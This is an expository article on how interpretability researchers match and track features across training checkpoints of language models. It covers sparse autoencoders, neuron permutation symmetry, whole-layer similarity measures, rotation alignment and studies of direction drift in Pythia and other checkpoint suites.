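# Tracking features across training checkpoints: drift, splitting, merging and matching

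## Features, neurons and training checkpoints

A neural network learns through a long series of small changes to its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training a language model can take from about a hundred thousand to more than a million of these steps, and developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, along the way. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents internally, such as whether a noun is plural. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside these networks, compare checkpoints to find out when a feature formed and what happened to it afterwards.

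Tracing a feature's history across checkpoints requires judging that the feature in the later checkpoint is the same one as in the earlier checkpoint, and nothing in the weights determines whether it is. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, says that a feature identified at one checkpoint has "no automatic counterpart at another".

### Activations, neurons and superposition

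A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the standard design, each token has a running vector called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds its output to. At any depth, the residual stream equals the token's initial vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far, and the numbers in it are the model's activations at that point. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes a family of models ranging in size from one with 6 layers and a residual stream of 512 numbers to one with 36 layers and a residual stream of 5,120 numbers.

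A neuron is one coordinate of a layer's activation vector, and its number is its position in that vector. Most neurons don't stand for a single feature. They are often polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated things. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to superposition, in which a model has more features to represent than neurons, so it spreads each feature over many neurons and each neuron takes part in many features.

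A toy case with two neurons shows how this can work. Suppose a model represents plural nouns by the direction (1, 0), French text by (−0.5, 0.87) and dates by (−0.5, −0.87). Plural nouns raise the first neuron's value, while French text and dates both lower it by the same amount, so a value of −0.5 there could mean either French text or a date. A feature is read by taking the dot product of the activation vector and the feature's direction, which means multiplying them coordinate by coordinate and adding the results. With only a plural noun present, the plural direction gives 1 and the other two give −0.5, which a cut-off at zero removes. With French text and a date together, the activation vector is (−1, 0), and each of those two features reads 0.5 instead of 1. The scheme works as long as few features are active at once. A real residual stream has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so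 it can hold far more directions with much less overlap.

The standard measure of that overlap is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) each have length 5, and their dot product is 24, so their cosine is 24/25 = 0.96 and they point in almost the same direction. The vectors (3, 4) and (−4, 3) are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. The cosine of (3, 4) and (6, 8) is 1 because they point in the same direction and the cosine doesn't depend on length. In many dimensions, two random directions are nearly always close to a right angle. The typical size of their cosine is about one over the square root of the number of dimensions, or 0.036 for a residual stream of 768 numbers. A cosine of 0.1 between two features is therefore weak, but larger than is typical for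 random directions.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

If features are directions that no single neuron marks, researchers need some way to find the directions. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns from the activations of the first. It builds a dictionary, a long list of directions, and reconstructs each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, write it in two lines. With x for the activation vector, the encoder computes f and the decoder computes the reconstruction:

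$$f = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

The function σ is typically a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of f is the activation of one latent, and a latent is one entry of the dictionary. Column i of the decoder matrix is the decoder direction of latent i. *From Weights to Features* (2026) defines this direction as the vector that the latent adds to the reconstruction per unit of activation.

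Training adjusts the matrices to lower a loss with two parts. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, use a common version, here for a single activation vector:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which grows in proportion to the total latent activation and is weighted by λ. Without it, the SAE could use thousands of latents for every token and explain nothing. The penalty favors reconstructing each vector from a few latents. However, training could also lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the decoder directions to compensate, which is one reason to fix the length of every decoder direction at one.

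Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, get sparsity without a penalty by keeping only the 32 largest latent activations for each token. Their dictionaries have 64 times as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions, or 49,152 latents for a 768-dimensional stream.

An SAE learns its latents without labels. A person or another language model then reads the passages on which a latent is most active and gives it a label such as "plural nouns". The latent is an estimate of a feature in the model and can be inaccurate.

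### Where the checkpoints come from

Firms that release a model's weights commonly release only the final version. Fewer projects publish checkpoints from throughout training, and research on how features change depends almost entirely on these checkpoints.

Pythia is still the main set of models used for this work. Biderman and colleagues saved each model at step 0, at powers of two from step 1 to step 512, and then every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. That gives 154 checkpoints for each of 16 models. The models come in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and each size was trained once on a large English text collection and once on a copy without near-duplicates. One step covers about 2.1 million tokens. For *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) later trained nine more runs at each of five small sizes, up to 410 million parameters, which added about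 7,000 checkpoints. Each run had its own random seed, which set the initial weights and the make-up of the training batches. Researchers can use these runs to check whether a change seen in one run also happens in the others.

Newer releases are larger. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) published all the intermediate checkpoints from every stage of training for models of 7 and 32 billion parameters. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (September 2026) describes a model with 16 billion parameters, 2.8 billion of them active for each token, and provides checkpoints from every major stage from pretraining to reinforcement learning. *Apertus 1.5* (October 2026) stores its major intermediate checkpoints as branches in the same online repositories as the finished models. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) uses several older families besides Pythia, including OLMo-2 at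 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters and the 7-billion-parameter models Amber and Crystal from the LLM360 project.

When checkpoints are saved matters more than how many there are. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied the matrix that turns Pythia's last activations into word predictions and found that it reorganises between 0.4 and 1.1 per cent of the way through training, around steps 500 to 1,600. A suite that starts saving at step 5,000, as TinyLlama does, misses this reorganisation. The paper also did not use Olmo 3, because its first stage has no checkpoint between steps 0 and 1,000.

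Researchers also save computing time by using only some of the checkpoints. He and colleagues used 32 of Pythia's 154 checkpoints, *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) used 27, and Stecher and colleagues used seven, with gaps of up to 40,000 steps between neighbours. A feature can change more between checkpoints that are further apart.

Checkpoint files need to be checked for duplicates, because comparing two identical files would make every feature look perfectly stable. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) gathered 40 checkpoints of the BLOOM models and found that 10 were byte-for-byte duplicates within the set. It excluded both members of each pair because the researchers couldn't tell which training step the file belonged to.

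### When are two features the same?

Suppose a researcher trains an SAE on one layer of a model at step 1,000. Latent 2,071 is active on "keys", "dogs" and "children" and on little else, so she labels it "plural noun". She then trains a second SAE on the same layer at step 143,000 and wants to know which of its latents, if any, is the plural-noun feature. She could look for a latent with the same index, the same direction, the same inputs or the same effect on the output. Here are three candidates, with invented numbers.

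| Latent at step 143,000 | Same index? | Cosine with the old direction | Active on | Effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,071 | yes | 0.02 | names of months | dates become harder to predict |
| 8,840 | no | 0.15 | nearly all plural nouns | "are" becomes less likely after plural subjects |
| 311 | no | 0.70 | plural animals only | "are" becomes less likely after "dogs", not after "keys" |

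Given the same two checkpoints, most people would match the plural-noun feature to 8,840. A researcher who matched by direction would pick 311 and report that the feature had narrowed, and one who matched by index would report that it had turned into a feature for months.

The index is the weakest of these tests. Separately trained SAEs number their latents arbitrarily, and the neurons in a layer can be reordered without changing what the network computes. Xu and colleagues made the numbers more meaningful by starting each checkpoint's SAE from the finished SAE of the previous checkpoint, so that latent 2,071 in one descends directly from latent 2,071 in the other. They then followed fixed indices through the series. In a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, some latents stayed with one token throughout. Others moved to a different token or to a broader concept, so even an inherited index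 doesn't always identify the same feature.

Direction is more promising within a single training run. Xu and colleagues argue that if the gradient never exceeds some size G, and the activations change by at most L times any change in the weights, then one step at learning rate η moves an activation vector by less than ηLG. Neighbouring steps should therefore have nearly the same geometry. But the bound is 1,000 times as large over 1,000 steps, and it assumes plain gradient descent, whereas Biderman and colleagues trained Pythia with Adam, which rescales the gradient. Xu and colleagues call the assumption idealised, and they measured directions that kept turning after the features' meanings had stabilised.

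To compare inputs, a researcher runs a fixed set of text, the reference set, through both checkpoints and checks whether the two latents are active on the same tokens. Stecher and colleagues did this with 20,000 token positions from the Pile, Pythia's training data, and accepted a match when the correlation between the two latents' activations was at least 0.5. They then selected about 50 long-lived latents in each of two Pythia models. At step 1,000, these latents' activations already correlated highly with their final activations, but the cosine between their early and final decoder directions was close to chance.

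Some of that contrast comes from the selection, which kept latents whose activations matched from checkpoint to checkpoint and so favored high correlations. It did not favor low cosines, so the difference in direction is harder to explain. It may partly reflect the SAE training, since each SAE started from new random weights and trained for only 4,000 steps.

Then there is the effect on the output. A model ends by giving every token in its vocabulary a score, the logit, which is the dot product of the last activation vector h with a vector w that belongs to that token. Training changes both. If a latent in the last layer has activation f and decoder direction d, its direct contribution to the score of "are" over "is" comes to

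$$f\; d \cdot (w_{are} - w_{is})$$

If f and d stay fixed while the two w vectors change, a latent that once favoured "is" can come to favour "are". He et al. found a similar effect in a Pythia model with one billion parameters. They took the last activation vector for the prompt "The keys to the cabinet" at step 1,000. This vector gave "is" the higher logit when scored with the w vectors from step 1,000, but gave "are" the higher logit when scored with those from the final checkpoint. The experiment used a whole activation vector, which combines many features, but the same arithmetic applies to each feature.

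For latents deeper in the model there is no such formula, and researchers measure the effect by ablation, which means setting the latent to zero and seeing how the output changes. Chanin and colleagues used ablation to show that a latent's inputs and its effect can differ widely, even within one dictionary for one model (Google's Gemma-2-2B). One latent was active on most tokens that start with S, but not on "short". When they asked the model for the first letter of "short", ablating a different latent, active on variants of the word "short", harmed the answer. That latent's decoder direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, but the latent was about five times as active as the main latent usually is. When the researchers removed that small component from its direction, ablating the latent no longer had much effect. On that prompt, then, a latent that appears from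 its inputs to represent one word had the effect expected of the "starts with S" latent.

How much the choice of test matters depends on how the researcher will use the match. A match on inputs may be enough to find when a model began to distinguish plural nouns, but it is not enough to reuse a direction found at step 1,000 as a detector or a control in the finished model. Stecher and colleagues tested a version of this reuse in the SAEs for the final checkpoint of the 160-million-parameter model. They gave the long-lived latents their decoder directions from step 1,000 and changed nothing else. The model's prediction loss rose by 0.96 nats (the usual unit for that loss), compared with 0.90 when they removed the same latents.

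## Why a neuron's number does not identify a feature

A neuron's number does not identify a feature. Neurons are still the obvious things to follow through training, because they come with the model and each has a fixed number. If neuron 17 in layer 4 is active on plural nouns at step 1,000, the same number refers to the same neuron at step 143,000 of that run, but the neuron may no longer be active on plural nouns. In a model from a separate training run, the number carries no information about what the neuron responds to.

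### Separate training runs

Take a tiny network with two hidden neurons. The first computes ReLU(x₁), the second computes ReLU(x₂), and the output is 2·ReLU(x₁) + 5·ReLU(x₂). Now swap the two neurons, along with the weights that lead into and out of them. The output becomes 5·ReLU(x₂) + 2·ReLU(x₁), which is the same number. This freedom is known as permutation symmetry. Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, write it for layer i with weights W, biases b and a permutation matrix P, which only reorders the entries of a vector:

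$$W_i' = P_i\,W_i\,P_{i-1}^\top, \qquad b_i' = P_i\,b_i$$

Here P_i reorders the neurons of layer i, and the transposed matrix undoes whatever reordering took place in the layer below. A hidden layer of 6,144 neurons has 6,144! possible orderings, a number with more than 20,000 digits, and the network computes the same function under all of them. (The coordinates of the residual stream are less free. Every layer reads and writes them, so a reordering or rotation has to apply throughout the model at once.)

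The random initial weights help determine the order of a run's neurons. Two PolyPythias runs with different seeds may both learn a neuron for plural nouns, but there is no reason for it to have the same number in both. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (Kutomanov, 2026) describes how neurons in ReLU networks can also be rescaled without changing the output. If a neuron's incoming weights and bias are doubled and its outgoing weights are halved, the output stays the same, but the neuron's activation doubles. Comparing weights directly can therefore show large differences between two networks that do exactly the same thing.

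### Checkpoints of one run

Each training step updates the weights in place without reordering the neurons, so neuron 17 at step 143,000 developed from neuron 17 at step 1,000.

Neurons could still trade roles gradually, but Sharma and colleagues found indirect evidence that this doesn't happen on a large scale. They looked for a permutation of one trained network's neurons that would keep error from rising much along a straight line between its weights and another network's. The same permutation worked for the two finished networks and for their partly trained versions at matching steps. If many neurons had traded places during training, it should have failed at some of those steps. But the test covers the network as a whole, so individual neurons could still have changed considerably.

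Comparing neurons by number within one run also fails, for two reasons. Most neurons are polysemantic, so a neuron can lose one of its features and keep the rest. A feature can also come to depend less on some neurons and more on others. For example, in a layer of two neurons, the plural-noun feature might move from the unit vector (1, 0) to the unit vector (0.6, 0.8) later in training.

| Measured on a plural noun | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
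|---|---|---|
| First neuron | 1 | 0.6 |
| Second neuron | 0 | 0.8 |
| Dot product with the old direction | 1 | 0.6 |
| Dot product with the checkpoint's own direction | 1 | 0.36 + 0.64 = 1 |

Someone comparing the checkpoints neuron by neuron would correctly report that the first neuron had weakened and the second had gained a role, but the feature is as strong as before. A later layer would receive the same signal as before if its weights had turned with the feature, and 0.6 of it if they had stayed at (1, 0).

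A second feature makes the neurons even harder to interpret. Suppose the direction for French text moves from (0, 1) to (−0.8, 0.6), staying at right angles to the plural feature. A plural noun in French text then produces activations of (1, 1) at the earlier checkpoint and (−0.2, 1.4) at the later one. The first neuron appears to have lost its function, but the dot product of the later activations with each feature's new direction is still 1.

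### The case for neurons

That example assumes that one can rotate the neuron coordinates freely, which is only partly true in a real model. The hidden neurons of an MLP, the part of each layer that processes every token separately, each pass through a nonlinearity. Suppose this is a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. French text without a plural noun should give (−0.8, 0.6), but the ReLU turns this into (0, 0.6). The value along the French direction is now 0.36, and the value along the plural direction is 0.48 even though the text has no plural noun. Reordering the neurons doesn't cause this problem, because the result is the same whether the ReLU is applied before or after the swap. The neuron axes therefore differ from other directions, and features may tend to line up with them during training. Researchers call this a privileged basis.

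Adam's updates also depend on the choice of axes. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size, so with a gradient of (1, 0) its first step moves one weight by the learning rate η. If the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, the same gradient becomes (0.71, 0.71), and Adam moves both weights by η, making the step 1.41 times as long. Plain gradient descent would take the same step either way. This dependence could give even the residual stream a preferred set of axes, although we can't tell from this arithmetic how strong the effect is.

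Pythia-1B shows some direct evidence of a privileged basis. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) compared classifiers that detect compound words from the neurons of layers 1 to 4 with classifiers that use the same activations multiplied by a random matrix. Those using the original neurons generally had lower loss. If the neuron axes were no different from any others, the transformed activations should have worked just as well.

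Some neurons also have recognisable counterparts in other models. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) ran about 10 million tokens of the Pile through pairs of similarly sized models from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen-2.5 families. They correlated the activations of every MLP neuron in one model with those of every MLP neuron in the other, and kept only the pairs in which each neuron was the other's nearest match. They call the neurons in these pairs Rosetta neurons.

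The number of Rosetta neurons grew as a power of the total number of neurons, with an exponent between about 0.5 and 0.7 in both language and vision models. The largest language models had about 2 million neurons, 50 times as many as the smallest, which had about 40,000. By the power law, they would have only 7 to 15 times as many Rosetta neurons, which is a smaller share of the total. The matching rule sets no minimum correlation, so some pairs could match by chance, but untrained networks produced few matches, and the number did not grow steadily with network size.

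Dravid and colleagues explain the shrinking share as a matter of limited capacity. In their simplified model, the importance of the r-th most important feature falls as r to the power −β, with β above 1, and the budget for keeping features apart grows in proportion to the number of neurons N. The best use of that budget gives the most important features a neuron each and leaves the rest in superposition. The number of features with a neuron of their own then grows as

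$$R(N) \propto N^{1/\beta}$$

so the measured exponents correspond to a β between about 1.4 and 2. Some of the matched neurons are very selective. The researchers ranked functions from a collection of code in several languages by the activation of one Rosetta neuron in Pythia-6.9B, and the top of the ranking was almost exactly the JavaScript subset (an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 is perfect). A neuron without a counterpart that also responded to JavaScript scored 0.09.

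This is good evidence that some single neurons represent single features. But a neuron's number still doesn't identify its feature, because the researchers had to use activations to find each neuron's partner.

### Do neurons keep their roles during training?

Rosetta neurons come from finished models. For checkpoints, the most favourable result comes from *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025), which studied five GPT-2 Small models with different seeds at 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 steps. The paper called a neuron universal if its best correlation with a neuron in another model was at least 0.5 higher than its best correlation with a randomly rotated version of that model's layer. More than 80 per cent of universal neurons were still universal at later checkpoints. But universal neurons made up only 5 to 6 per cent of all neurons, and the first checkpoint was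 already a quarter of the way through training. The paper also counted a neuron as persistent if it still had a close counterpart in the other model, which doesn't directly test whether the neuron's own activations had stayed the same.

A small group of neurons with a strong effect on one behaviour can also last. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) tracked the neurons in Pythia-1B that matter most for subject-verb agreement. At a fixed threshold of causal effect, the set shrank from 555 neurons to 83, then 42, then 21, then rose to 41 and ended at 31. Most of its members came from earlier sets. For example, 70 of the 83 were among the original 555, and 29 of the final 31 were in the preceding set of 41.

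Larger or broader sets look much less stable. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Pre-training*, scored MLP neurons by how much each raised the probability of the right answer to 906 prompts, such as one asking for a country's capital. They compared the top 1 per cent at successive checkpoints, dividing the number of shared neurons by the number in at least one of the two sets. In OLMo-7B this overlap never exceeded 10.2 per cent and fell to 4.9 per cent by step 600,000. Chance would give about 0.5 per cent, so the sets are related, but even at the highest overlap fewer than a fifth of the top neurons were still in the top 1 per cent at the next checkpoint.

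The overlap reached 44.2 per cent in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small networks called experts. Wang and colleagues concluded that OLMoE settles early. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for caution about that conclusion. It ranked the neurons in each layer by how much they contributed to the layer's output on text from a given domain. The median correlation of the rankings was 0.94 between neighbouring checkpoints of OLMoE's pretraining, but 0.34 between the first and last checkpoints. For a second model, OpenMoE, the figures were 0.84 and 0.45. Small changes had added up, and comparing only neighbouring checkpoints would have missed the total change. However, the ranking measures how much a neuron contributes, and a neuron can keep its rank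 while its meaning changes.

The most direct test is in Wilam (2026). *Representational drift in a code model* follows 169 pieces of Python, such as the "for" loop and the function "len", through 35 checkpoints of OpenCoder-1.5B. At each checkpoint, Wilam compared prompts where the construct had its normal role with prompts where the same token appeared elsewhere, such as in a comment. He counted the 5 per cent of MLP neurons (7,373) that responded most to the role as the construct's carriers. Repeating the comparison at the same checkpoint with new prompts gave a set that overlapped the first by about 84 per cent, so the other 16 per cent is measurement noise.

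The carriers of all 169 constructs were still changing when the record ended at 2 trillion tokens. Over 20,000 to 30,000 steps near the end, the share of carriers that dropped out was 30 percentage points above the noise level. The model's behaviour had mostly settled long before. Wilam could measure the model's loss on 16 constructs because their grammar restricts what can come next. In 20 of 24 series, that loss was flat from 84 billion tokens onwards.

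At the last checkpoint, Wilam removed the neurons that then carried these constructs, which raised the loss by 0.40 nats more than removing a random set of the same size. Removing the carriers identified at 84 billion tokens raised it by only 0.14 nats more, and the uncertainty interval included zero. The early list of neuron numbers had therefore lost most and perhaps all of its value, even though the model still handled the constructs just as well. Of the neurons that left a set, 57 per cent later came back, compared with 17 per cent of similar neurons outside the set. Wilam interprets this as a lasting pool of suitable neurons, with different ones active at different times.

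The study covers one run of one model on generated Python, and it could not have detected carriers that settled gradually after about 500 billion tokens. It doesn't contradict the agreement result, because a few dozen neurons chosen for their causal effect can persist while the membership of a set of several thousand, chosen for how they respond, keeps changing. A researcher who wants to follow a feature's neurons by number has to check whether those neurons persist.

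### Whole-layer measures

One way to avoid matching neurons is to compare entire layers. Run the reference set through both checkpoints and put the activations in two tables, X and Y, with a row for each token and a column for each neuron. After subtracting each column's mean, the linear form of centered kernel alignment (CKA) is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\;\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

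where the subscript F means the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The score is 1 when the two tables have the same arrangement of tokens, up to a rotation and an overall change of scale. Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) takes a different route, which Lan and colleagues set out in steps. It reduces each table to the directions with the most variance, finds pairs of directions, one from each table, whose values correlate as highly as possible, and averages those correlations. It also ignores any stretching of the directions that it keeps.

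Both measures give a score of 1 for the plural and French example, where the two features turned together. That score is right for checking whether the layer still holds the same information. But neither measure depends on how the features are oriented, so neither can show that a direction found at the earlier checkpoint no longer works.

CKA and SVCCA can't show which feature changed. If a layer has 100 independent features of equal variance, each at right angles to the others, and one is replaced with something unrelated, both measures come to 0.99, whichever feature it was. SVCCA would also give 0.99 if all 100 features had changed slightly, each correlating at 0.99 with its earlier version. Changes to rare features are even harder to detect, because a feature that is seldom active has little variance. If the replaced feature has a hundredth of the variance of the others, CKA falls by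 only about one part in a million, and SVCCA may discard that feature's direction before making the comparison.

Lan and colleagues had to match latents before they could use SVCCA to compare SAEs from different language models. They applied SVCCA to the decoder directions, so each row of the table was a latent instead of a token, and the latents came in an arbitrary order. They paired each latent with the one in the other model whose activations correlated with it most, then computed a score for the whole set and compared it with the scores of random pairings.

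## How a feature's direction drifts during training

When the plural-noun feature rotated from (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8), a later layer still received the full signal if its own weights had rotated the same way. A whole transformer can rotate like this without changing what it computes. So when a feature's direction changes, a researcher has to determine whether the rest of the model rotated with it or the feature moved relative to everything else.

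### Turning the whole space

Let h be the residual stream vector for one token. Some weight matrices write to the stream, meaning that the model adds their output to h. These are the token embeddings and the output matrices of each layer. Others read from it, meaning that they take h as input. These include the input matrices of each layer and the unembedding matrix, which turns the last activation vector into logits. Now take any rotation matrix R, for which RᵀR is the identity matrix, and change all of them together:

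$$W_{write}' = R\,W_{write}, \qquad W_{read}' = W_{read}\,R^\top$$

Since h is a sum of written vectors, it becomes Rh, and every reading matrix produces the same output as before:

$$W_{read}'\,(R\,h) = W_{read}\,R^\top R\,h = W_{read}\,h$$

A normalisation layer usually sits between the stream and each matrix that reads from it. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) writes the common RMSNorm version as n(h) = √d h/‖h‖, where d is the number of dimensions. A rotation R doesn't change a vector's length, so n(Rh) = R n(h) and the identity still holds. The layer also multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, but one can fold the gains into the next matrix before rotating. Pythia uses LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, so the symmetry is exact only for rotations that leave the direction (1, 1, …, 1) unchanged.

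He and colleagues point out another exact symmetry just before the logits. Doubling a coordinate's gain and bias in the final normalisation and halving the matching column of the unembedding matrix leaves every logit the same. But a token's vector in that matrix could change from (1, 1) to (0.5, 1), a turn of 18 degrees. The change is a stretch, so no rotation of the whole space would undo it for every token.

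### What could make it turn

These symmetries allow feature directions to turn, but they aren't evidence that training turns them. Small weight changes along an exact symmetry leave the loss unchanged, so the gradient has no component along the symmetry.

Suppose a model writes a feature along (1, 0) and reads it with (1, 2), and a larger dot product between these vectors would lower the loss. Gradient descent with learning rate η adds η(1, 2) to the write vector and η(1, 0) to the read vector, so each turns towards the other. The table gives the angle each vector turns through, multiplied by the vector's squared length, which is its contribution to a shared rotation.

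| | Gradient descent | First step of Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Write vector (1, 0) | 2η anticlockwise | η anticlockwise |
| Read vector (1, 2) | 2η clockwise | 2η clockwise |
| Shared rotation | none | η clockwise |

Adam rescales each weight's gradient, so its first step adds η(1, 1) to the write vector instead of η(1, 2), and the two turns no longer cancel.

Adam and rounding errors are the most likely direct causes of a shared rotation. Noise from the choice of training batch doesn't push the vectors toward one, because the loss on each batch has the same symmetry. Plain weight decay generally doesn't either, because it shortens each vector without turning it. It can have a small effect when the gains are unequal, since the symmetry is then no longer a plain rotation of the stored weights. Even if every step has zero component along the rotation, the steps could in principle add up to a rotation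 as the weights change relative to each other, much as a falling cat turns over with no angular momentum by changing its shape.

Individual features can still turn. In the example, both vectors turned under plain gradient descent. Batch noise can also move features relative to one another where this hardly affects the loss, and new features can shift the directions of old ones. This kind of drift needs no special explanation, but it is the kind that can break a detector or change what the model does.

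### Taking the shared rotation out

To separate the two, a researcher can look for the single rotation that best maps one checkpoint's activations onto the other's, and then measure what is left. This is orthogonal Procrustes alignment. It starts from the same two centred tables of activations as CKA, here called A and B. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026), which uses the method to align a model's activations in different languages, gives the problem and its solution:

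$$R = \arg\min_{R^\top R = I} \|A R - B\|_F, \qquad A^\top B = U \Sigma V^\top \;\Rightarrow\; R = U V^\top$$

The second formula uses the singular value decomposition, a standard way of splitting a matrix into two orthogonal matrices and a set of stretches. Keeping U and V and dropping the stretches Σ gives the answer directly. (It can include a reflection, which also preserves angles.)

*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) lists the method's requirements, including paired points and equal numbers of dimensions. Checkpoints of one run meet both. *Dynamics of Meaning* (2026), a study of how Sinhala words changed over several centuries, reports the size of the rotation, ‖R − I‖, and the error that remains after it. Both measures would suit checkpoints just as well.

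In the earlier example, the plural feature moved to (0.6, 0.8) and the French feature moved from (0, 1) to (−0.8, 0.6). Each has a cosine of 0.6 with its old direction, and alignment raises both to 1. Now suppose only the plural feature moves and French stays at (0, 1). The best rotation is then about 27 degrees, half of the plural feature's turn, and after alignment both features have a cosine of 0.89 with their old directions. These cosines are below 1 because the angle between the features changed, which is correct, but French also appears to have moved because a rotation fitted to both features splits the error between them.

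The angles between features are therefore a safer guide. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* states that two sets of vectors differ only by a rotation and an overall scale exactly when, after centring, their tables of dot products agree up to scale. The paper also notes that the usual training loss fixes representations only up to an invertible linear map, which can stretch and shear, so a rotation is not guaranteed to align two sets of representations.

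Even so, a single rotation can often align two sets of activations well. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) took language models trained separately on different languages and used a sentence's activations in one model to look up its translation in another. The top result was correct 0.2 per cent of the time without alignment and 88.7 per cent of the time after a single rotation. Those models shared no starting weights or training text, so the result is little evidence of how far one model rotates during a run. But it does show that cosines computed without alignment can badly understate what two sets of activations share.

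Fitting the rotation to a small sample of features would overstate how much of the drift it explains, because a rotation can closely align even unrelated directions. For two unrelated sets of 50 random directions in 768 dimensions, the best rotation brings the average cosine between partners to about 0.98. This is possible because nearly every pair within each set is close to a right angle, so the dot products in the two sets are almost the same. Researchers therefore have to fit the rotation on some tokens or features and test it on others.

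### Following directions with SAE-Track

The most detailed record of direction drift comes from SAE-Track, a method in which Xu and colleagues start each checkpoint's SAE from the previous checkpoint's trained SAE. Their main series follows layer 4 of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model. The first SAE started from random weights and trained on 300 million tokens, while each later one needed only 5 or 15 million. The series includes all of the first 33 checkpoints, up to step 22,000, and then every fifth one, at intervals of 5,000 steps.

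Xu and colleagues' continuity theorem bounds how far activations can move in one step, but it allows a large total change. A direction that turned by 0.001 degrees at each step, always the same way, would turn by 143 degrees over Pythia's 143,000 steps. If the same small turns went in random directions, the total would typically be about 0.4 degrees. The theorem gives reason to expect a warm start to work between checkpoints that are close together, and Xu and colleagues list sparse checkpoints among the reasons why early features can't always be followed.

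They describe three phases. During initialisation and warm-up, some latents are already active on a single token such as "century", and most of the rest look like noise. In the emergent phase, which they illustrate with checkpoints from steps 5,000 to 11,000, latents for broader concepts form. In the convergent phase, both the single-token latents and the broader ones settle.

Xu and colleagues sampled 256 latents and read the passages on which each was most active at successive checkpoints. They sorted the latents into three patterns: maintaining a token, shifting to a different token or concept, and grouping, in which noisy activity gathers around one token or concept. Some changes are subtler than these labels suggest. For example, one latent at first responded to the word "firm" in any sense, including "hold firm", but ended up active only on firms that are companies. The sorting depends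 on human judgement, which the paper lists as a limitation.

A numerical measure supports the view that features develop gradually. For each latent, the researchers took the 25 tokens that activated it most at the final checkpoint. They computed the average cosine similarity between those tokens' activation vectors at each earlier checkpoint and subtracted the average for random tokens. The result was high from the start for single-token latents and rose smoothly for most concept latents. Because the measure uses tokens chosen at the final checkpoint, it can only track features that exist there, and would miss one that formed early and then disappeared.

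Xu and colleagues compared each latent's decoder direction during training with its final direction. The cosine similarity started low, rose quickly in the emergent phase and levelled off. Many latents kept changing direction after their meaning had settled. The researchers found a similar pattern in four other layers of the model, in Pythia models of 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, and in two GPT-2 models. In the smaller GPT-2, nearly all activation vectors pointed the same way at one early stage, which disrupted the tracking.

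A direction's cosine with its final direction must reach 1 at the final checkpoint, even if the direction wanders at random, so the rise is weak evidence that features converge. The levelling off is more informative, but Pythia's learning rate falls during training, which slows every change in the weights, including changes in directions that would not otherwise settle. Xu and colleagues also compared decoder directions without first aligning the checkpoints, so their curves combine any shared rotation with movement of features relative to one another. Either could explain the finding that directions turn after meanings settle.

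### Do inherited weights create the continuity?

An SAE that starts from its predecessor's solution and trains briefly will tend to stay near it. Several dictionaries may describe a checkpoint about equally well, and the warm start favours the one closest to the previous dictionary, so some of the stability in SAE-Track could come from the method. The method could also overstate drift. By the end of the series the dictionary has trained on hundreds of millions of extra tokens, and a latent might change direction because the SAE is still improving, even if the model's feature has stopped drifting.

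Xu and colleagues were concerned that early SAEs might use up latents on simple features and leave too few for the complex features that come later. As a control, they ran the chain backwards, starting with the SAE for the final checkpoint and fine-tuning it on earlier and earlier ones. The progress measure and the decoder cosines followed the same overall course in reverse, so a shortage of latents is unlikely to explain the original results. But each SAE in the backward chain also inherits its weights from a neighbour, so the control can't show how much continuity comes from inheritance. The last SAE in the forward chain had similar reconstruction and sparsity to one trained from scratch on the final checkpoint. This shows that it is a normal SAE, but the two may still contain different latents.

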